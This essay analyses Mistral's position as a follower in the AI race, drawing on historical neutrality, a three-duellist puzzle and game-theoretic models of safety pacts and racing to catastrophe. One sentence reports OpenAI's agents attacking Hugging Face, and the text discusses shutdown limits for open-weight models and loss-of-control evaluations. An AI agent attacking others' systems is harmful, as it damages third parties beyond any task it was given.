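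In the model, a developer also gets the same outside help however many others open their AI models. In practice, volunteers probably prefer the best open model, and at least five Chinese ones score higher than Mistral Large 4. Mistral therefore likely gains less than it would if everyone else were closed. A follower that cuts a 20-point gap to 18 is also still losing the race, so opening its model is more useful for winning customers and staff than for catching up.

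The model also has no term for harm. Mensch told TIME, "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models", and argued that governments should regulate how people use AI instead of the models themselves. His position was easier to defend in 2024. A regulator can punish a criminal who misuses a downloaded model, but only after the harm has happened, and neither the regulator nor Mistral can take the model back.

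### What Mistral conceded in Paris

Mensch signed the Paris Call on 9 November, six weeks after telling CNBC that Mistral would not slow down. The two positions are consistent because the Call includes requests for developers to provide disclosure, outside evaluation and ways to shut models down, but none for slower development. It also leaves Mistral free to decide what to build.

He did make a concession on the risks. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the evaluations should pay particular attention to cyberattacks, to biological, chemical and nuclear dangers, and to the loss of control over AI systems. In February he had called such extreme risks science fiction. He may still think so and regard the tests as harmless, but Mistral will now find it harder to argue that nobody needs to run them.

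In theory, disclosure places little burden on Mistral. The company still owes the safety framework it promised in Seoul, and the Call adds no obvious pressure. The French president's office gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

The promise to build shutdown mechanisms is harder for Mistral to keep than for Anthropic. Mistral can switch off a model on its own servers, but only the people running downloaded copies can switch those off, and some may not want to. Mensch's reassurance that operators can always turn AI off is therefore weakest for the open models he sells as the safer choice for customers.

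Mistral also has a strong interest in how governments carry out their side of the Call. They promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. If someone strips the safeguards from a Mistral model and uses it in an attack, a law could hold that person liable, or Mistral, or both. How governments assign liability could matter far more to an open-weight developer than the cost of an audit, and signing gives Mistral a better chance to influence their decision.

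### Whether one refusal can undo everyone's restraint

The leaders reply to the followers, as Anthropic did in its warning about a slowdown, that restraint fails if somebody refuses to take part. A follower can cause this problem just by reaching the level at which the leaders stopped, even if it doesn't win the race.

Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agree not to release models that can break into well-defended systems by themselves. A year later, a follower that refused to join trains such a model and publishes the weights. Criminals and governments can download what the leaders held back, and the leaders lose most of their reason to wait. A closed model would do less damage because its owner could still restrict access or withdraw it. Publishing the weights protects the follower's customers from being cut off, but it also makes its refusal more dangerous to everyone else.

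This is a good argument for restraint later, but not for Mistral to slow down today. Its models are some way behind the leaders', and stopping them now would prevent little harm and add to the concentration that Mensch fears. A follower could keep training at full speed and promise that, once its models reach a dangerous level of ability, it will run the same checks as the leaders before publishing any weights. The promise would hardly constrain it until it caught up. Mistral could make the promise more credible by publishing the framework it owes.

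Military customers could make such a promise difficult to keep. Gizmodo reported that when Pope Leo XIV called for AI to be "disarmed", Mensch answered that Europe's adversaries were using the technology and that "we do need to have our own capabilities". A government that had bought Mistral's models for defence might not let the company stop at a limit that the government's adversaries ignored. Mistral could build a stronger model for that government and keep the weights private, but it would then be running a closed model for a powerful patron.

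## What the history of neutrality shows

Small states have tried to stay out of stronger powers' wars for at least 2,400 years. Switzerland has managed it for two centuries, but the Netherlands, also neutral, fell to Germany in five days in 1940. A company like Mistral can learn from both, although it differs from a state in important ways.

### Corcyra and Melos

The oldest surviving arguments about neutrality are in *History of the Peloponnesian War*, an account of the war between Athens and Sparta by the Athenian general Thucydides. He admits he made his speakers say what he thought each occasion demanded, so the speeches are better evidence of how Greeks thought about neutrality than of anyone's exact words.

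Corcyra, now Corfu, had joined neither the Athenian nor the Spartan alliance, because it did not want to share in "risks of their choosing". By 433 BC it was fighting Corinth, an ally of Sparta. It won a sea battle alone, but Corinth began to gather a larger fleet, and Corcyra had no allies to help it. Its envoys told the Athenians that staying out of alliances had once looked like wise precaution but had turned out to be "folly and weakness".

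Corcyra also had a strong navy to offer. In Thucydides, its envoys advise Athens to stop any other naval power from existing or, failing that, to befriend the strongest one. Athens allied with Corcyra and sent thirty ships, which drew it into the kind of entanglement that Corcyra had spent years avoiding. Corinth took its complaints to Sparta, and the quarrel helped to start the Peloponnesian War.

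The small island of Melos did much worse. It was a Spartan colony but stayed out of the war until the Athenians plundered its land. In 416 BC they came back with more than 3,000 soldiers and demanded that it become a tribute-paying ally. The Melians offered to be friends of Athens and allies of neither side. Athens refused, because its subjects would see an independent island as proof of Athenian weakness. The Melians replied that attacking one neutral would turn all the others into enemies. They held out, hoping for Spartan help, but none came. When they surrendered, the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

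Athens wanted Corcyra's ships and had no use for Melos except as an example to others. E-IR, an academic website on international relations, concludes that neutrality depends partly on whether larger powers accept it. Athens had tolerated a neutral Melos before the war, when the two were on good terms. The island's policy had changed little when Athens decided it was dangerous.

### Washington and Jefferson

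In April 1793, with Britain and France at war, President George Washington declared the United States neutral, although it had been France's ally since 1778. He explained his reasons three years later in *Washington's Farewell Address to the People of the United States*.

His advice is less strict than its reputation. He warned only against permanent alliances and thought the country could "safely trust to temporary alliances for extraordinary emergencies" if it kept up its defences. He also wanted it to honour the treaties it had already signed, but not extend them.

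Washington thought that a weak nation attached to a powerful one was doomed to be its "satellite". The weaker nation's people would imagine that they shared the stronger nation's interests and would adopt its enemies. A country that accepted favours would give up "a portion of its independence" in return, and the giver might still call it ungrateful. Europe's quarrels had little to do with America, and the ocean made it hard for Europeans to punish America for staying out of them. But he wrote that a predominant motive for neutrality was to gain time for a young country to grow strong enough to control its own fortunes.

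A smaller developer could adopt George Washington's advice on trade almost unchanged. He wanted to do business with everyone, neither give nor seek exclusive favours, and keep commercial agreements temporary. A two-year chip contract would fit that advice, but an exclusive licence like the one OpenAI once gave Microsoft would not. His argument that America's distance from Europe allowed it to stay neutral is less helpful, because Mistral sells to many of the same customers as OpenAI.

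Thomas Jefferson put the policy more strictly in his first inaugural address, in March 1801, promising "peace, commerce, and honest friendship with all nations, entangling alliances with none". A year later he learned that France was about to take over New Orleans, the port through which much American farm produce reached the sea. He wrote to his envoy in Paris that if this happened, "we must marry ourselves to the British fleet and nation", and he made sure the French heard about it. He was evidently willing to make an exception to his policy in an emergency, but he never had to, because France sold the whole Louisiana territory to the United States in 1803.

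### What the law asks of neutrals

The duties of neutrals were largely a matter of custom until 1907, when a peace conference at The Hague wrote many of them into two conventions, one for war on land and one for war at sea. The main rules are fairly simple:

- The warring sides may not march troops or supplies across neutral territory, and the neutral must not let them.
- A neutral government may not give or sell warships or ammunition to either side. Private firms in its territory may sell arms, but any limits the government puts on this trade must apply to both sides alike.
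- The neutral must detain soldiers from either side's army who take refuge in its territory.
- If the neutral uses force against an intruder, nobody may treat that as a hostile act.

Neutrality therefore takes effort, some of it in peacetime. According to E-IR, a neutral state needs some armed forces and a record of predictable behaviour, or nobody will believe in its neutrality. Switzerland stayed out of the United Nations until 2002 because it feared that joining would make its neutrality less credible.

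A neutral AI developer would have to be just as consistent. It would have trouble persuading OpenAI that it was neutral if it rented most of its chips from an investor in Anthropic.

### The weakest of three duellists

A puzzle from game theory provides a surprisingly strong argument for staying out of a fight. Three duellists take turns shooting until only one is alive. The weakest hits his target one time in three, the middle one hits two times in three, and the strongest never misses. They shoot in order from weakest to strongest.

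The weakest does best to fire into the air. The middle duellist will then shoot at the strongest, who would otherwise kill him on the next turn. This can go two ways:

- The middle duellist hits, with a chance of 2/3. The weakest now has the first shot in a duel between two. He hits at once with a chance of 1/3. With a chance of 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, both miss and they are back where they started. His chance of winning, *p*, is therefore 1/3 + (2/9)*p*, which gives *p* = 3/7.
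- The middle duellist misses, with a chance of 1/3. The strongest kills him, and the weakest has one shot at the strongest, with a chance of 1/3.

Overall, the weakest duellist's chance of surviving is (2/3 × 3/7) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 25/63, or about 40%, compared with 38% for the middle duellist and 22% for the strongest.

If the weakest aims at the strongest instead, a hit leaves him worse off than a miss, because the middle duellist then gets the first shot at him and his chance of survival falls to 1/7. Overall, counting hits and misses, he survives 31% of the time. Aiming at the middle duellist gives him only a 26% chance, because if he hits, the strongest kills him at once.

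These odds depend on the two stronger duellists shooting at each other. If they agree to remove the weakest first, he can't survive a round in which he wastes his shot. Melos was in roughly this position, because Athens and Sparta were formally at peace in 416 BC and Athens had soldiers to spare. The leading AI developers do seem to worry more about each other than about Mistral, but they can hurt it without trying to. GPT-6 Luna undercuts Mistral Large 4 whether or not OpenAI was thinking of Mistral when it set the price.

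The weakest duellist also benefits from the fixed order of turns, since whoever wins the first exchange has to wait while he shoots. Suppose that anyone who hits an opponent may shoot again at once. A leading AI developer might gain a similar advantage if it could take over a beaten rival's customers and chips, or use its own models to speed up its research. The weakest duellist's chances of survival then change a good deal:

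| Weakest duellist's first shot | Fixed turns | A hit earns another shot |
|---|---|---|
| Into the air | 40% | 10% |
| At the strongest | 31% | 21% |
| At the middle one | 26% | 17% |

Firing into the air is now the third duelist's worst choice, because whoever wins the fight between the other two will already be aiming at him. So a follower that expects the winner of the AI race to pull away quickly has much less reason to stay neutral.

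Even with fixed turns, neutrality barely helps a duellist who rarely hits his target. If the weakest duellist hits only one time in ten, he survives 13% of the time by firing into the air and 12% by aiming at the strongest. Mistral is probably closer to this case than to the original puzzle.

### When neutrality held

Most of Europe declared itself neutral in September 1939. By 1945 only Ireland, Portugal, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and a few tiny states had stayed out of the war. That is a poor record, but small states with allies often did no better. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in about five weeks, even though it had treaties with Britain and France.

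Belgium had the best legal protection of any neutral in 1914, since five great powers, including Prussia, had guaranteed its neutrality in 1839. But Germany's easiest route around France's border fortresses was through Belgium. On 2 August Germany asked for free passage and offered to pay for any damage. Belgium refused, and German troops crossed the border on 4 August. The guarantee did not keep them out, but it helped bring Britain into the war on Belgium's side, and Belgium recovered its independence in 1918.

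The same German army went round the Netherlands. Its chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, wanted the country left alone as a "windpipe" through which Germany could still import goods if Britain blockaded its ports. In 1940 German commanders wanted the Dutch coast and airfields for the war against Britain, and wanted to get there before the British did, so they attacked on 10 May. Dutch policy was much the same in both wars, but the German plan had changed.

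Switzerland was even more exposed from the summer of 1940, with Germany and its partners on almost every side. German officers planned an invasion, but Hitler never ordered it. The Swiss had called up more than 400,000 of their about four million people and prepared to blow up the Alpine railway tunnels that carried goods between Germany and Italy. They also sold Germany arms and bought gold from its central bank, much of it looted. It is hard to tell how much their army and their usefulness to Germany each did to prevent an invasion. They were also lucky that Germany needed its troops in the Soviet Union from 1941.

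Sweden badly bent the rules of neutrality by selling Germany iron ore and letting German soldiers cross its territory. These favours worked partly because Germany dominated the region and no rival was close enough to punish Sweden for them. A smaller AI developer facing three leaders of similar strength has a harder task, because if it does Anthropic a large favour, OpenAI and Google can both retaliate.

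American neutrality after 1793 lasted nineteen years at most. It was very profitable at first, because American ships could trade with both Britain and France, but each resented American trade with the other. After the United States signed a treaty with Britain in 1794, France seized more than 300 American ships, and the two countries fought an undeclared naval war from 1798 to 1800. Britain forced thousands of American sailors into its own navy. In 1807 Jefferson tried to punish both sides by banning all exports, which fell from $108 million to $22 million in a year. In 1812 the United States declared war on Britain.

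Washington might still have called this a success. He wanted time, and between 1790 and 1810 the American population grew from about four million to more than seven million. A smaller developer can use the same argument only if it is growing faster than the leaders. Mistral is raising money and buying chips at a rate that would have seemed extraordinary a few years ago, but Anthropic, one of the leaders, is doing the same.

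Finland and Sweden gave up their neutrality more recently. Finland, which had fought the Soviet Union twice and shared a long border with it, stayed neutral during the Cold War largely to reassure Moscow. Sweden had not fought a war since 1814. Both loosened their policy by joining the European Union in 1995, but they did not apply to join NATO until after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Finnish support for joining NATO rose from about a quarter to about three quarters within months, and both countries applied that May.

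Finland and Sweden used something like Washington's exception for emergencies, though the alliance they chose was meant to last. This worked because NATO was willing to admit them and their armed forces had trained with NATO's for decades. Even so, Finland waited almost a year for membership and Sweden almost two, because any single member could hold up an application. A developer that plans to stay neutral until things get dangerous may find that its chosen ally is slow to answer or no longer needs it.

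### What small states learn from a war

Political scientists disagree about why some small states choose neutrality and others alliances. Walt's theory predicts that small states will look for allies when a threat grows. Reiter's *Learning, Realism, and Alliances* (1994) tested the simpler idea that leaders keep the policy their country followed in the last world war if it worked and change it if it failed.

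His sample was the peacetime choices of small powers in the twentieth century, after each of the two world wars. For each country, he recorded whether it had an alliance with a great power, or wanted one and could find no partner. He counted neutrality as a failure if the country was invaded. Alliances were harder to score, so he used what he called a crude measure, comparing a country's losses in the war with its gains in the settlement afterwards. Because a country's policy mostly stays the same from one year to the next, he sampled years at intervals instead of counting every year as new evidence.

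A country's experience in the last world war very strongly predicted its choice between alliance and neutrality. The level of threat it faced made only a marginal difference, and more threatened countries may even have been less likely to seek allies.

*Crucible of Beliefs* (Reiter, 1996) adds case studies of why Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway joined NATO while Sweden, Switzerland and Ireland did not. Germany had invaded the first three in 1940, when they were neutral, but had not invaded the other three.

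Geography may explain part of this pattern. The places that Germany wanted in 1940 could also have been the places that most needed protection in 1949, or that NATO most wanted. Reiter tried to account for threats, partly with military spending figures, but such measures are rough. He also acknowledges that Belgium doesn't fit his theory. It allied with France after the First World War, as the theory predicts, but returned to neutrality in 1936, mainly for domestic reasons, and Germany invaded it again four years later.

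Sweden's decision to apply to NATO in 2022 is also hard to square with Reiter's account. Neutrality had kept Sweden out of both world wars, so by that account it should have stayed neutral. Instead, it changed its policy within months because of the threat from Russia, as Walt would have expected. Switzerland, Austria and Ireland, which are further from Russia, didn't apply. Still, a few recent decisions can't overturn a pattern across many countries, and the war in Ukraine may have been shocking enough that even countries not fighting in it learned from it.

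The study explains what small states choose, but Reiter does not claim that experience makes their choices better. He points out that the experience of all small powers would be a less biased guide than a country's own. A follower could also make the mistake of trusting only its own experience. The loss of access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, which Mensch cites, was a real warning, but only one event. Mistral would learn more by also looking at companies that relied on a leader for years without trouble.

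### Between Washington and Beijing

Countries now face a version of the old problem, because most of the best AI models come from the United States and most of the strongest open ones from China. Anton Leicht's argument in AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) is about "middle powers", advanced economies such as Canada, Japan, India and much of Europe that don't build leading systems of their own. He thinks the two great powers may leave them little room, depending on what each decides that winning means:

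- If both treat AI mainly as a weapon, they will keep their best models for a trusted circle. Middle powers will have to choose a patron, make themselves hard to replace and prove that they can guard the models against theft.
- If both treat AI mainly as something to sell, as oil producers treat oil, a country with enough income can buy from either. It may even play one against the other, somewhat as India has stayed on workable terms with China while trading closely with the United States.
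- If the United States restricts its models and China spreads cheap ones, middle powers have to choose between a costly place at the frontier and an inexpensive place behind it. Leicht considers this the hardest case, because a country that picks the cheap side may find out too late that it needed the best models.

A great power can also take a middle course and sell AI in return for loyalty. The Biden administration's rules on exporting chips worked roughly like this before the Trump administration withdrew them.

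Leicht expects three technical questions to influence the outcome. Governments have more reason to restrict access to AI if it proves more useful for war than for business. They also gain more from restricting it if open models stay far behind closed ones, because rivals can't simply copy what is withheld. Chips give the United States power over other countries only while they stay scarce and American companies control most of them. In July 2025, Leicht put the best open models about six months behind and found the evidence mixed on all three questions.

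Some later events support his worry. In June 2026, for example, an American order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. The best open models are well behind the closed ones but far cheaper, so the world looks most like Leicht's third case.

But the United States restored access, and its companies are clearly trying to sell as much AI as they can abroad. Countries can also mix suppliers more easily than they can mix military alliances. A French hospital could use an American model for its hardest work and keep a Chinese or French one on its own computers in case it loses access to the American one. AI Frontiers goes too far in claiming that middle powers control none of the resources they need. The Netherlands has ASML's chip-making machines, and France has a developer that owns the weights of its models, even if those models are weaker.

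On this evidence, neutral countries have less freedom than they did in 2025, but they still have some. A smaller developer may not get to decide for itself whether to stay neutral. If France joined a trusted American circle, Mistral might have to stop running Chinese models alongside its own, regardless of what it had promised its customers about independence.

### Can a company be neutral?

Belgium's main problem in 1914 was its location. A company has no territory for an army to cross, but a rival can buy it. Most citizens are worse off when their country loses its independence, while shareholders may make a fortune from selling their company. Melos could have kept its land by paying tribute, and people still argue about whether it was right to refuse. It would not be surprising if the owners of a small AI company accepted a similar offer that came with a large payment.

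A rival can also dismantle a company without buying it, by hiring its researchers, as Microsoft did at Inflection. A neutral developer therefore needs different defences from Switzerland's. Founders who control enough votes can turn down a buyer, and a company with steady revenue can pay its staff enough to stay. Mistral's €3 billion helps with this, though it is far too little to win the race.

No law gives a neutral company the rights that the Hague Conventions give a neutral state. A supplier that wants to cut off a customer, as Anthropic largely did with Windsurf, mostly has to worry about its contracts.

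Competition law occasionally protects a neutral company from takeover. Nvidia agreed in 2020 to buy Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's rivals also used. The Federal Trade Commission sued to stop the deal, arguing that Nvidia could use Arm to hold those rivals back, and Nvidia gave up in 2022. The regulators were protecting Arm's customers more than Arm, but they also kept Arm independent. Like Britain's guarantee to Belgium, this protection depends on an outsider with its own reasons to step in. A regulator would have less reason to protect Mistral, because its customers could switch to stronger open models, while Arm's designs were hard to replace.

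The end of the race may also be worse for neutrals than the end of most wars. The Allies had no wish to rule Switzerland in 1945. But a company that built AI far beyond everyone else's could take all the customers or, in the ending that Altman called terrible, cut its rivals off from chips. A developer that had stayed neutral would then be no safer than one that had backed the loser. If the race instead settles into an ordinary market with several strong sellers, a neutral could do well for decades, as Arm did. The case for neutrality is therefore much stronger for a follower that expects several winners, while one that expects a single winner has good reason to use its influence early.

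Neutrality also does not protect against somebody else's accident. On 28 April 1986, alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden because a worker had radioactive dust on his shoes. Wind had carried the dust from Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier. Sweden's neutrality in the Cold War did nothing to prevent this. Hugging Face was in much the same position when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

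Sweden's instruments helped other countries too, because the Soviet government admitted the accident only after the Swedes began asking questions. Within five months, governments had negotiated a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. The Soviet Union and the United States joined it, as did Sweden, Finland, Austria and Switzerland, and none of the four had to give up its neutrality. Countries send their reports through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which, according to E-IR, has its headquarters in Vienna because Austria was neutral.

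A smaller developer could likewise refuse to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI and still sign an agreement that obliges both to report their accidents. The two leaders might even let it hold the reports, though they would want to be sure it wasn't using them to improve its own models.

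## When a safety pact pays a developer that is behind

Reporting accidents is a small burden for a developer, but a pact that slows its work could make it lose the race. A developer that is behind therefore has to weigh its chance of winning against the chance of a disaster. Simple mathematical models can help, mainly by showing which facts would change whether it should join. Nobody can measure the quantities in these models well enough to treat the results as forecasts.

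### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. It works like this:

- Each team has a capability, *c*, which is its skill at building AI. This is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
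- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins. With an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's win is as bad as a disaster.

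The maximum µ determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 0.5, even the weakest team can overtake the strongest by dropping all its precautions while the strongest keeps its own. If µ is 10, dropping precautions rarely changes who wins.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. The best team wins, and its safety level is

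*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

The second team can overtake the leader only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It gains by overtaking only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so Δ/*e* is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

With an enmity of 0.7 and a lead of 0.35, the winner's safety is 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. If the lead shrinks to 0.07, the risk rises to 90%. If the lead stays at 0.35 but enmity falls by half, the leader can choose complete safety. This supports strengthening a careful leader, but it also suggests that making losing less painful is an alternative.

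A pact could help both teams. The table shows what each would get with an enmity of 0.7 and a lead of 0.35, if the pact required complete safety:

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| No pact | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Both keep the pact | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| The follower secretly breaks it | 0.20 | 0.65 |

The pact doubles both teams' payoffs, but the follower can get more than twice its pact payoff by cheating. A leader that expects this will also break the pact unless it can check what the follower is doing.

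### The number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk of disaster before anyone knows how capable the teams will be. In the formulas below, *n* is the number of teams, and *L* is a limit that separates races where skill matters little from those where it matters more.

| What each team will know | *L* | Risk if µ is below *L* | Risk if µ is *L* or more |
|---|---|---|---|
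| Nobody's capability | *en* | 1 − µ/*L* | 0 |
| Only its own | *en* − *e* + 1 | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*L*) | *L*^*n*/((*n* + 1)µ^*n*) |
| Everyone's | *e* | 1 − µ/((*n* + 1)*L*) | 1 − µ/((*n* + 1)*L*) + (µ − *L*)^(*n* + 1)/((*n* + 1)*L*µ^*n*) |

The risk therefore depends on what teams know and how many teams there are. With an enmity of 0.7, a µ of 0.5 and everyone's capability known, the risk is 76% with two teams, 82% with three and 88% with five. These levels are too high to take literally. The risk rises with the number of teams because the best two of five are likely to be closer in capability than the best two of three, which leaves the winner less room for caution.

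Extra teams also make the race more dangerous when nobody knows anyone's capability. But they can make it safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With a µ of 6, the risk falls from 2.7% with two teams to 1.7% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to change the number of teams is to encourage mergers. That is good advice before the race has taken shape, but once the teams know their positions, it matters a lot which teams merge. The winner's safety then depends only on its lead over the second team, so it doesn't change if the third team drops out. But the race becomes more dangerous if the second and third teams merge and get closer to the leader.

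### A follower's choice

Real developers can't be sure who will win, so a follower has to weigh the odds. Suppose the leaders offer it a place in a pact to slow down. As before, winning is worth 1 and a disaster 0. A rival's win is worth 0.3, which is the same as an enmity of 0.7. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates for any real company.

| What happens | Follower's chance of finishing first | Risk of disaster | Value to the follower |
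|---|---|---|---|
| It refuses and the pact collapses | 10% | 20% | 0.296 |
| It joins | 5% | 5% | 0.318 |
| It refuses and the pact holds without it | 20% | 10% | 0.396 |

A developer that joins has a 5% chance of finishing first, which is worth 1, and a 95% chance that a rival does, which is worth 0.3. Multiplying the expected value of those outcomes by the 95% chance of avoiding a disaster gives the value of joining: 0.95 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 0.318. The other two values come from the same calculation, which assumes that a disaster is equally likely whoever finishes first.

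The follower should join if the pact would collapse without it. Joining halves its chance of winning but makes the race much safer, for a net gain of 0.022, or about 2% of the value of winning. If the pact would hold anyway, the follower does better by staying out, because the leaders' restraint lowers the risk of disaster for everyone and doubles the follower's chance of overtaking them. In that case, the follower would want compensation of at least 0.078, or about 8% of the value of winning, to join.

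A follower that isn't sure whether a pact needs it to hold should usually refuse to join. Joining a pact that would have held anyway leaves it 0.078 worse off, while saving a pact leaves it only 0.022 better off. It should therefore join only if it thinks the pact has at least a 78% chance of collapsing without it.

Several followers can cause a pact to fail this way even if they all want it to survive. Suppose there are five of them, and the pact can withstand two refusals but not three. A follower's choice then decides whether the pact survives only if exactly two of the other four refuse. If each of the others is as likely to refuse as to join, the chance of this is 37.5%. The chance that the pact survives whatever the follower does is 31%, and in that case joining leaves the follower 0.078 worse off. On average it loses by joining, and the other four can make the same calculation.

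### Which assumption matters most

Whether the pact would survive a refusal matters most, because it reverses the follower's decision without any change to the other numbers. But those numbers can reverse it too if they change enough:

| Assumption | Value used | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a rival's win | 0.3 | Below 0.18, refuse even if pivotal. Above 0.73, join even if not pivotal. |
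| Chance of winning if the pact collapses | 10% | Above 14%, refuse even if pivotal. |
| Risk of disaster if the pact collapses | 20% | Below 14%, refuse even if pivotal. |
| Chance of winning outside a pact that holds | 20% | Below about 8%, join even if not pivotal. |

The case for joining a pact that would fail without the follower is quite weak. A follower that puts the risk of an unrestrained race at 13% instead of 20% should refuse even if the pact then fails, and experts' estimates of such risks differ by far more than that.

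The value a developer places on a rival's win depends partly on who the rival is. A European developer might be fairly content for Anthropic to win but horrified if a Chinese state laboratory did, or the reverse. The value also depends on what the winner would do next. If the losers could remain profitable businesses, a rival's win might be worth 0.8 to them, and they would have little reason to stay out of the pact.

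However large a disaster might be, fear of it is a reason to join a pact only if joining makes the disaster less likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which developers deploy their AI too early, whatever the size of the shared catastrophe, because they lose so much by coming second. The follower's calculation shows how this can happen. If the risk of disaster were 10% in all three cases, refusing would be better than joining even if the pact collapsed, at 0.333 against 0.302.

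A pact that wants Mistral as a member has a problem, because Mistral's own restraint would hardly change the risk. Mistral's chance of finishing first is also probably close to zero with or without a pact. The race then gives it no strong reason to join or refuse, so its decision depends on more ordinary considerations, such as the cost of audits or the chance to influence future rules. Free safety testing could be enough compensation for it to join.

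### Why large coalitions fall apart

Cartels have the same problem. A cartel raises prices by producing less, but a firm outside it can sell as much as it likes at the higher price. Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues set out two conditions for a lasting cartel in *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (1983). A cartel is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining.

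In the example, the follower gets 0.318 inside the safety pact and 0.396 outside it. If the pact could survive without the follower, the pact that includes it is internally unstable, because the follower would gain by leaving. The smaller pact is externally stable with respect to this follower, because the follower would lose by joining.

Scott Barrett applied these conditions to environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). He found that a treaty with no outside enforcer can attract many countries mainly when it achieves little more than they would have achieved separately. Few countries stay in when cooperation would bring large gains.

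A small example of this kind of model shows why. Suppose each unit of caution taken by one of ten identical developers gives each of the ten 1 point, and the developer taking it loses points equal to half the square of the total units it takes. A developer acting alone chooses one unit. Members of a pact take one another's benefits into account, so each chooses as many units as the pact has members.

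| Members of the pact | Points for each member | Points for each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – |

All ten would do far better in a full pact than in any of the others. But a developer that left it would get 81.5 points if the other nine stayed. Members continue to gain by leaving until only three are left, at which point a member gets 11.5 points whether it leaves or stays.

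There are also three leading AI developers. The match is a coincidence, since the leaders aren't identical and the result depends on how costs rise. Still, a pact among only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is more likely to last than an equally demanding pact among twenty companies. The Seoul commitments did attract 20 companies, but they let each one set its own limits on risk, which is roughly what one would expect from Barrett's result.

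One remedy is for the pact to take effect only once all the main developers have signed, so that none can refuse and still benefit from the others' restraint. The disadvantage is that any one developer can then block the pact, or threaten to do so unless it gets better terms. That threat is less credible from a developer that would be worse off without a pact.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, relied on two other remedies. Its members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and from 1990 they ran a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. AI developers could copy the fund more easily than the trade restrictions, because a joint refusal to deal with outsiders might count as an illegal boycott.

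### Who should pay whom

The leaders in the example could compensate the follower and still gain. Suppose there are three equally strong leaders, which also value a rival's win at 0.3. If the follower joins a pact that would have held without it, the risk of disaster falls from 10% to 5% and each leader's chance of winning rises from about 27% to 32%. Each leader gains about 0.058, for a total of 0.173, which is more than twice the 0.078 that the follower needs.

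But no leader would pay the 0.078 alone, since each gains only 0.058. At least two must share the cost, and each would prefer the others to pay, so the leaders also have a free-rider problem. This calculation assumes that winning is worth the same amount to all four companies. At $100 billion, the follower would need $7.8 billion, more than twice what Mistral raised in September.

Paying a rival to slow down also carries a legal risk. The Supreme Court ruled in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013) that a drug company can violate antitrust law by paying a competitor to delay selling a cheaper version of its drug. A leader that paid Meta to postpone a model could face a similar case. Helping a follower with safety testing would be easier to defend because the follower could still compete.

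Developers can also share the prize after the race. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied a promise by every developer to give a large part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. They added this promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. It makes the developers less desperate to win, because the winner keeps less of the prize and the losers value some of what the money does. If developers pledge a share *t* of the prize, enmity is in effect multiplied by

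(1 − *t*)/(1 − *tw*),

where *w* is how much they mind the money going to those causes, on the same scale as enmity.

In the earlier race, enmity is 0.7 and the lead is 0.35. If every developer pledges half the prize and *w* is 0.4, effective enmity falls to about 0.44 and the winner's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Both developers have a reason to sign, because the winner's payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.64, even after the donation, and the follower's rises from 0.15 to 0.36.

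Bova and colleagues propose that the promise should bind the winner only if every competitor has signed, which rules out free-riding. They found that developers would gain from such a promise in a wide range of races, especially the most dangerous ones. But the promise is less useful to a leader that is far ahead. With a lead of 0.7 or more, the leader in this example would already choose complete safety, so the promise would cut its payoff from 1 to 0.8. Bova and colleagues also acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to ignore the courts and keep the money.

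A leader that is far ahead may need a concession from the follower. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine pacts in which two powerful states use tamper-resistant parts in AI chips to check or enforce the rules. In their model, keeping the pact is worth 1 to each state. Outside the pact, winning the race is worth more than 1, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0.

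In one of Aarne and Petrie's examples, winning is worth 1.5, joining the pact is worth 1 to each state, and an unrestricted race has a 10% risk of catastrophe. A state with a 74% chance of winning does about equally well inside and outside the pact. A leader with an 80% chance would get 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 outside, so it would refuse to join, while the laggard would get only 0.27 outside. Aarne and Petrie note that the laggard can offer concessions to make joining worthwhile for the leader. If the laggard gave up slightly more than 0.08 and the leader gained the same amount, the laggard would still have about 0.92, more than three times what it could expect from a race.

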